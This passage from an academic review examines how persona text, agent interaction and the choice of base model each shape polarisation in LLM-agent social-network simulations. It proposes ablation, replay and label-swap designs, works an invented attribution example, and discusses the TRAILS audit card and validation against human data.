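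Demographics hardly affected the agents' behaviour. News engagement differed by at most about 21% between education levels, whereas even the weakest intervention increased it more than eightfold. Leaving party affiliation out of the personas avoids the partisan confound, but Li and colleagues did not measure polarisation. Agents this similar might have little to polarise over, as was true of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' prompted agents.

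### The base model as a third source

So far, the two candidates for what shapes a simulated network have been persona and interaction. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) provides evidence for a third, the base model, meaning the language model that runs an agent. Its personas came from Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, and each consisted of an account's name, bio and up to five posts. The posts are real, but models wrote them, so the study has no human benchmark.

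The researchers ran 214 simulations, each with a network of 20, 30 or 40 agents running on a mix of two, three or four models. They used five open-weight models of similar size: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Magistral Small from Mistral, and versions of Qwen, GLM and Gemma. Agents posted and commented for 100 steps without being told which model ran each agent. The researchers ran the same persona on different models in different runs so that they could separate the persona's popularity from the model's.

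With the rest of the set-up fixed, a persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral. Agents on gpt-oss received the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included them. The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post the base model and the persona each explained. The last two columns repeat the calculation on data not used to fit the statistical model.

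| Models in the network | Base model | Persona | Base model, new data | Persona, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative value means that predictions from the persona were less accurate than guessing the average for everyone. With two models, the persona mattered about as much as the base model, but with four, the persona had no predictive value.

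Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the base model's influence grows as more models join the network. The choice of models may explain much of that growth. Every four-model run included both gpt-oss, the most popular model, and Magistral, the least popular. If the researchers used all combinations equally often, only one in ten two-model runs and three in ten three-model runs included both. A network with both extremes will show larger differences between models whatever its size. Leaving out all runs with a particular model also changed the two-model figure from 10.2% to between 2.3% and 25.2%, depending on the model. The percentages are therefore specific to these five models.

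Differences in how many comments the models attract seem to come from how they write. From a single post or comment, a classifier correctly identified the model (out of five) 92% of the time, but the persona (out of 43) only 33% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for style and length, knowing the base model barely improved their predictions of engagement.

This result is closer to the unequal attention on Larooij and Törnberg's platform than to its party split. Comments per post measure attention, not polarisation, because a comment may express agreement, hostility or neither. The agents had no parties, and the researchers did not track opinions. Agents on every model favoured posts by gpt-oss, and Magistral agents commented on one another less than chance would predict, so the agents were not simply favouring their own model.

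The base model should still be treated as a factor alongside persona and interaction, because it changes the effects of both. The earlier notation then becomes Y(p, i, m), where m is the model. When all agents run on one model, m is constant, so it can't explain why one agent is more popular than another. It can still shift the result for the whole network, and a single-model study can't detect this. Such a study measures a persona line's effect only on that model, and as Bin Tareaf found, another model may respond in the opposite way.

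Mixing models to make a population more varied can confound party with model. If more of the Democratic personas happened to run on gpt-oss, Democrats would attract more attention than Republicans because of the model rather than their party. Roytburg and Ippolito prevent this by rotating the models so that every persona runs on each one.

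## Experiments that separate persona effects from interaction effects

Roytburg and Ippolito could separate persona effects from base-model effects because they ran every persona on every model. Separating persona effects from interaction effects requires the same kind of deliberate variation. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) names three processes that can produce the same outcome: the model retrieves patterns from its training text, it complies with the role in its prompt, or the agents actually influence one another. In a partisan network, these correspond roughly to stereotype content, instructions such as "You hate Democrats", and interaction dynamics. A good match with human data does not show which process produced the outcome, because several mixtures of the three would match equally well. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with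 Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) therefore uses the measured effect of an intervention as evidence and checks whether it holds across models and wordings.

### Removing the interaction

Subtracting the segregation of a no-interaction baseline from that of a normal run gives the effect of interaction for those personas.

The subtraction misleads if agents face one kind of choice in the baseline and another on the platform. For example, the questionnaire that Michailidis and colleagues used had no equivalent of picking one post out of ten. With a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which was far more selective when choosing from a list, such a baseline would make the agents look too tolerant, and the researcher would attribute the difference to interaction. A better baseline copies the platform's steps. Each agent sees ten posts by real people, half from each side, reposts one, reads the author's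 biography and decides whether to follow, but none of its choices affects what it or anyone else sees next.

Interaction consists of exposure, in which agents read what others write, and feedback, in which their choices change what they and others see later. Researchers can separate the two by recording every feed in a live run, then restarting the simulation and showing each agent its recorded feed for each turn, whatever it now chooses. Agents still read one another's posts, but their choices no longer affect later feeds. The difference between the live and replayed runs estimates the effect of feedback.

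That estimate of feedback's effect can be far too low, because the recording preserves the results of earlier feedback. By the later turns, half of a typical agent's feed came from accounts it had followed in the live run, most of them on its own side. If it sees the same feed again, it will probably choose its own side again, and feedback will seem to have had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by scrambling the feeds, so that each agent receives posts recorded for randomly chosen other agents. The content stays the same but no longer matches the agent's earlier choices. Researchers should scramble the order of posts in a separate test, since the first few posts in a feed can draw most of the engagement. They also need to hide or freeze follower and repost counts, which would otherwise carry other agents' choices into the replay.

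### Changing the persona

Persona ablation removes genuine partisanship along with any exaggeration. It also shortens the prompt, which may give the remaining lines more influence. Deleting an equally long line about country music would provide a control for the change in length. If that changed the network as much as deleting "You hate Democrats", the persona's length would be a more likely cause than its politics. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, recommend using negative controls, which are changes that should make no difference, alongside ablations.

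Rewriting a statement can be more informative than deleting it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how cooperative norms emerge, tests a standard prompt that gives each agent's tendency to cooperate as a number, along with two variants. One variant removes the tendency and all guidance about it, while the other drops only the number and keeps a description in words. The effects differed by model. For a partisan persona, the equivalent would be to replace "You hate Democrats", which is the researcher's interpretation of a respondent's answer, with the answer itself, "You rated the Democratic Party 9 out of 100".

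Another design swaps only the party label. Two copies of the Ohio respondent's persona, one labelled Republican and the other Democrat, see the same ten posts over many repetitions, and any systematic difference in their choices comes from the label. Mosleh and colleagues similarly assigned party at random to their Twitter accounts, although they varied the party of the stranger and not of the person choosing. The swap works poorly on a full persona, because the model may react to contradictions such as a "strong Democrat" who hates Democrats and voted for Trump. Deleting the conflicting lines first avoids this, but the result then applies only to the shortened persona. Invented hobbies can conflict with the new label less obviously, because the model may have written "church suppers" to fit the original one. If an agent switches from following Republicans to following Democrats, the label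 decides which side it follows, but the agent may be just as selective as before.

Arbitrary group labels, such as "Velk" and "Toma", remove political associations because the training text contains nothing about these groups. If agents separate more in a live run than in a no-interaction baseline with the same labels, interaction can deepen a division without stereotypes. The soccer test by Michailidis and colleagues comes closest to this design so far, but models have learned many associations with soccer fans from their training text. Caticha and colleagues used meaningless labels, but their agents were not language models.

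Neutral group names are hard to choose. Red and blue are unsuitable in an American simulation because they are party colours, and even invented names may sound foreign or hostile, so researchers should draw new ones for each run. Psychology experiments have found that people often favour a group to which they were randomly assigned, and a model may reproduce this result because the set-up resembles those experiments. A null result would also be ambiguous, because interaction might have no effect on invented groups such as the Velk and the Toma but still increase hostility between partisans who already dislike each other.

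If a simulation starts with a network, researchers can shuffle the same personas across its positions to test whether an outcome depends on the persona or on its position, such as a hub with many neighbours. But a random shuffle also scatters like-minded neighbours, which changes the network's homophily. In their hub experiment, Ye and colleagues corrected for this by swapping ties until homophily returned to its intended range. The hub networks still behaved quite differently from an earlier network with similar homophily, so matching homophily did not make the networks equivalent. Shuffling is less useful on platforms where agents choose their own ties, because an agent's position is then partly a result of its persona.

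### A worked example with four kinds of run

Combining persona ablation with a no-interaction baseline gives four kinds of run. The numbers below are invented values of the in-party excess, which is the E-I index with its sign reversed. A value of 1 means every tie stays within a party, and 0 means half of the ties cross party lines.

| Invented in-party excess | Interaction | No interaction |
|---|---|---|
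| Full persona | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ablated persona | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The deleted statements add 0.40 when agents interact (0.80 − 0.40) and 0.30 when they do not (0.60 − 0.30). Interaction adds 0.20 with full personas and 0.10 with ablated ones. Each factor therefore has a larger effect when the other is present.

Full personas with interaction exceed ablated personas without it by 0.50. How much of that difference is attributed to each factor depends on which is added first. Adding the persona statements first attributes 0.30 to them and 0.20 to interaction. Adding interaction first attributes 0.40 to the statements and 0.10 to interaction. Averaging the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, attributes 0.35 (70%) to the persona and 0.15 (30%) to interaction. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the data, so a report should also state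 that the persona's share ranges from 60% to 80% depending on the order.

Neither factor accounts for the remaining 0.30. Ablated agents produce it without interacting, because of the ideology, religion and other details left in the text and whatever the model infers from them. Some of it may be realistic. The persona's contribution is therefore 70% of the 0.50 difference, not 70% of the full 0.80 polarisation.

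The percentage also depends on how much the researcher deletes. Suppose removing ideology as well lowers the bottom row to 0.15 and 0.10. The difference to be divided then grows to 0.70, and the persona's average share rises to 82%, even though the full simulation is unchanged.

The persona's share also depends on the scale used to measure segregation. An excess of 0.80 means nine ties within a party for each tie across parties, and the ratios in the other three cells are 4, 2.3 and 1.9. If the researcher measures segregation by the logarithm of these odds, a common choice for proportions, the persona's average share is 67% and its range widens to 49–86%. The excess cannot rise above 1, so it compresses differences among highly segregated networks, while the log odds spread them out.

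Percentage shares make no sense when persona and interaction have opposite effects on segregation. If interaction reduced segregation, as information about other agents' popularity apparently did in Chang and colleagues' friendship networks, its share would be negative and the persona's would exceed 100%. Reporting all four values, with their uncertainty across runs, is more useful than reporting any single share.

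### Crossing persona with feed and model

Li and Tao recommend sweeps that change one component at a time. In the example, removing only the persona statements from the full simulation would give a drop of 0.40, and removing only the interaction would give a drop of 0.20. These add up to 0.60, more than the 0.50 drop from removing both, because the sweep counts their joint effect twice. A sweep that adds each component separately to the barest simulation would leave out the joint effect and give a total of only 0.40. Running every combination of the factors avoids both errors.

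In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues calculated a quantity close to this joint effect. They measured how much the persona's format changed cooperation when two copies of a model played each other, and subtracted the average size of the change against scripted opponents. In the invented example, the equivalent is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. For the change from prose to bullet points, the result was 0.48 for GPT-5.2, 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.09 for DeepSeek V3.2. Interaction strengthened this persona effect in the first three models and slightly weakened it in the fourth. The formula uses only the size of each change, so it would give zero if interaction reversed an effect without changing its size, whereas signed values would show the reversal.

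Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran random combinations of settings, and their results are further evidence that the effect of one setting can depend on another. Agreement among Qwen2.5 agents fell by 0.107 on average when they couldn't see their own earlier survey answers, but by only 0.004 when they could. Agreement among Minitaur agents fell by 0.095 either way. The effect of seeing their own answers also depended on population size. With 64 agents, it had no clear effect on how often agents who changed their minds joined the majority, but with 1,024 it raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. Homophily, by contrast, affected the sorting of opinions in the same direction regardless of model or population size, so experiments don't need to test every combination for every pair of factors.

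For partisan networks, the most useful factor to vary after persona and interaction is probably the model, because it can change the direction of a persona effect. Comparing a chronological feed with a bridging one shows which kind of interaction segregates agents more, but agents still interact even with a random feed. A study that varies only the feed therefore still needs a run without interaction to separate persona effects from interaction effects.

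### Testing for stereotypes

None of these designs isolates stereotype content on its own. Ablation removes the label together with everything the model infers from it. A label swap measures the label's total influence, part of which is legitimate, because knowing that someone is a Republican helps predict whom she follows.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make a related distinction. A model that avoids stereotypes by assuming that half of chief executives are women would be less accurate, since about 90% of those at the largest American companies are men. A model that portrays most pharmacists as men would also be inaccurate, because most American pharmacists are now women. A generalisation is an error in a simulation only if it doesn't match the people being simulated, so identifying stereotype content requires human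 data as well as changing the persona's label.

A suitable experiment would keep the stated attitudes fixed and change only the label. The persona would give the respondent's party ratings and positions on issues, and call her a Republican in one version and an independent in the other. The human comparison would use people with the same ratings and positions, some of whom call themselves Republicans and some independents. Both groups would make the same choices about whom to follow. If M is the share of agents who refuse to follow a Democrat, H is the share of people who do, and a stands for the stated attitudes, then

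stereotype excess = [M(a, Republican) − M(a, independent)] − [H(a, Republican) − H(a, independent)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the label raises refusals from 40% to 85% among agents and from 40% to 52% among people. The label then adds 45 points for agents and 12 for people. Since the attitudes are the same in both versions, neither they nor an instruction in the text can explain the 33-point difference.

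This comparison is limited because party identification isn't randomly assigned, so Republicans and independents who gave identical answers may still differ in ways the survey missed. The difference between them can be used to check how much information a label should give the model, but it is not the label's causal effect. Respondents with the same ratings and positions are also scarce, so researchers would have to match them approximately or use a statistical model. The agents would also need to match the spread of human choices as well as the average. *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the studies it reviewed explicitly checked how much behaviour varied, and that most of those that did found less variation than among people.

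Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking the model to predict what a person would do, as an expert might, instead of telling it to be that person. They propose this to improve accuracy, but it could help test whether the split comes from the model following a role. "You hate Democrats" tells an agent how to play its role, whereas "This respondent hates Democrats" gives a forecaster information. If the split shrank under the second wording, the role instruction would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, it would probably reflect the model's predictions of how such people behave. The two prompts differ in other respects, though, and a forecaster that always picks the most likely choice would make everyone in a group behave alike.

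### The persona checklist

Michailidis and colleagues end their study with eight recommendations for building personas. The right-hand column of the table gives an example of why each is useful.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Publish the exact prompt and the rules that produced it | A rating of 10 becomes hatred, while 11 produces no line |
| Report private personas and public biographies separately | Removing partisan lines from biographies alone changed little |
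| State which attributes are meant as instructions | A survey rating can work as an order to avoid opponents |
| Remove components separately and cumulatively, with statistical tests | Deleting the hate list first can hide its effect |
| Reword the persona without changing its facts | Prose and bullet points produced different behaviour |
| Compare results with several human findings | No set of deletions matched every benchmark |
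| Report the direction and size of effects in several models | High neuroticism had opposite effects in Llama and Qwen |
| Vary the component that the conclusion is about | Six platform changes left the personas untouched |

Publishing the prompt and the conversion rules takes almost no effort and may be the most valuable item, because it lets other researchers run the missing experiments. Stating which attributes are meant as instructions is less useful, because the researcher's intention doesn't determine how a line affects a model's output. "You are a strong Republican" contains no instruction, yet it affected follow answers more than the explicit hatred did.

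Michailidis and colleagues are right that a claim about platform architecture requires varying the architecture while holding personas fixed, but this is not enough. Larooij and Törnberg took this approach, and their results still could not show whether the platform or the personas had divided the network. Researchers also need to run the simulation with and without interaction, and to vary persona content in both conditions. The checklist includes neither step, although Michailidis and colleagues did question their agents before any interaction. They acknowledge that they did not explore how personas combine with other sources of distortion.

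Comparison with several benchmarks also helps only if the simulated and human figures measure the same thing, which they don't in the paper's own comparison with Halberstam and Knight.

### The TRAILS taxonomy and the audit card

Ye and colleagues' broader framework, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), divides the choices behind a simulation into two types. Design choices change the simulated system, and cover the model, personas, beliefs, memory, rules of interaction, interventions, environment and population. Representation choices change only how the prompt presents that system, for example through formatting, the order of instructions or the choice of synonyms.

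An accompanying audit card has five steps. Researchers state their claim, decide which choices to vary and whether each is relevant to the claim, register the plan before they see results, report how much the outcome changed, and limit the conclusion accordingly. They then label the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. A claim is scope-limited if it holds only under some socially meaningful conditions, and implementation-sensitive if it depends on choices that should not matter.

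How a claim is classified depends on the judgement of relevance. In the 2025 platform simulation, for example, deleting a few persona lines sharply reduced the party split. If the claim is that hostile partisans will segregate even on a simple platform, those lines define the population, and the claim is scope-limited. If the claim is that the architecture of social media segregates people in general, the same lines are an implementation choice, and the claim is implementation-sensitive. The card cannot settle which reading is right, but researchers would have to choose one to fill it in before running the simulation.

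The taxonomy is less helpful with party labels. Ye and colleagues classify replacing "Left" with "Democrat" as a change of wording, like renaming "Agent A" to "Alice". But in the ablation, deleting the party label changed agents' behaviour a great deal even though their ideology stayed in the prompt, which suggests that ideology and party are far from interchangeable to a model. An auditor who followed the taxonomy literally could dismiss an important stereotype effect as sensitivity to phrasing.

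Ye and colleagues only partly demonstrate the card. They state that they did not preregister their case studies, and they varied the format of personas but not the content. Their follow-up also reversed the entries for activity and feed size, so the result of one audit, which rests on a limited number of runs, is provisional.

### The cost of an adequate audit

Ye and colleagues accept that varying everything is impractical. A design with two personas, three conditions (no interaction, a replayed feed and a live feed), four models and ten repetitions needs 240 runs, and each run of a platform like Larooij and Törnberg's can take several hours.

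Measuring joint effects takes an especially large number of runs. In the invented example, the joint effect of persona and interaction is 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 that the persona adds when agents interact. If results vary equally in all four conditions, estimating the joint effect with the same relative precision takes 32 times as many runs per condition. Its smaller size accounts for a factor of 16, and combining four averages instead of two doubles that. Using the same random seeds across conditions reduces the noise, but probably not enough to offset this increase.

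Ye and colleagues reply that the strength of an audit should depend on the claim. Someone exploring an idea needs to check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. Someone explaining why a network polarises needs to test rival causes, and someone advising a platform or government needs the most evidence. This answers much of the objection, because only the more ambitious claims require the expensive experiments. A third of the 240 runs also take less time, because they involve no interaction and researchers can process all the agents in parallel. Researchers can also do fewer runs by sampling combinations at random. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues covered a space of 1,024 combinations with 523 runs of their trained personas, though this meant ignoring effects that involve more than two factors.

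### Simulated agents as evidence about people

Even a perfect audit would not show whether the agents behave like people. Ye and colleagues respond that a claim deserves more weight if it holds across different designs and models, even if it remains weaker than evidence from human subjects. This is true only up to a point, because different models learn from similar text and may share the same stereotypes, so an artefact can appear in all of them.

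Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the main obstacles to realistic simulation, including uniform answers, bias and excessive agreeableness, are tractable, and that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. Their strongest evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments. Anthis and colleagues write that, after correction for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, compared with 84% for laypeople. These figures must be correlations, because one older model scored −9% on the same scale. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variation, which is still impressive.

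The evidence from survey experiments also concerns a different task, because participants answer questions and do not build a network together. Anthis and colleagues note that accuracy was substantially lower for particular groups than for the whole population, and partisan simulations depend on differences between groups. They also discourage researchers from simply stating demographics in the prompt, which is how most of the platform studies build their agents.

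Li and Tao argue that feeds, incentives and the order in which agents act shape collective behaviour, so human-like agents alone would not make it realistic, a view they contrast with that of Anthis and colleagues. They propose a formal description of a simulation that specifies separately who sees what, who acts when and how the environment changes. Some modellers worry that this would bring back the rigid rules that language models were supposed to replace. Li and Tao answer that leaving such rules out moves the assumptions into prompts and software, where they are harder to find. Specifying these parts separately also lets a researcher switch off the interaction without changing the personas, which is useful for the experiments described here.

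Li and Tao are right that more accurate agents would make the no-interaction column of the four-run table more realistic but would not by themselves validate the column with interaction. Personas are still not secondary, because a realistic feed cannot correct an agent that rejects every opponent.

*Position: Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols before anyone relies on these simulators in high-stakes settings. Shared protocols would make persona effects comparable across studies, which they rarely are now. However, researchers could adjust personas until their simulations match a shared benchmark. The share of cross-party ties would be a poor benchmark, because two networks can have the same share and still give the same person quite different friends.

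Researchers can measure without human data how much of a simulated split comes from the persona text, but they need human data to judge whether that amount is excessive. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that matching past human results cannot guarantee that a model is free of systematic bias in a new case. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind that work, warns that a model's errors may be related to the variables under study. Party is an obvious candidate, because the label that defines the groups may also cause the errors.

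Researchers could instead collect some human data on the same task and use them to correct the model. For a partisan network, they could show several hundred survey respondents the same ten posts and biographies that the agents see, then measure the agents' errors separately for strong partisans, mild partisans and independents. This would calibrate the choices agents make alone, but calibrating the effect of interaction would be much harder, because groups of real people would have to build networks both with and without seeing what the others do.
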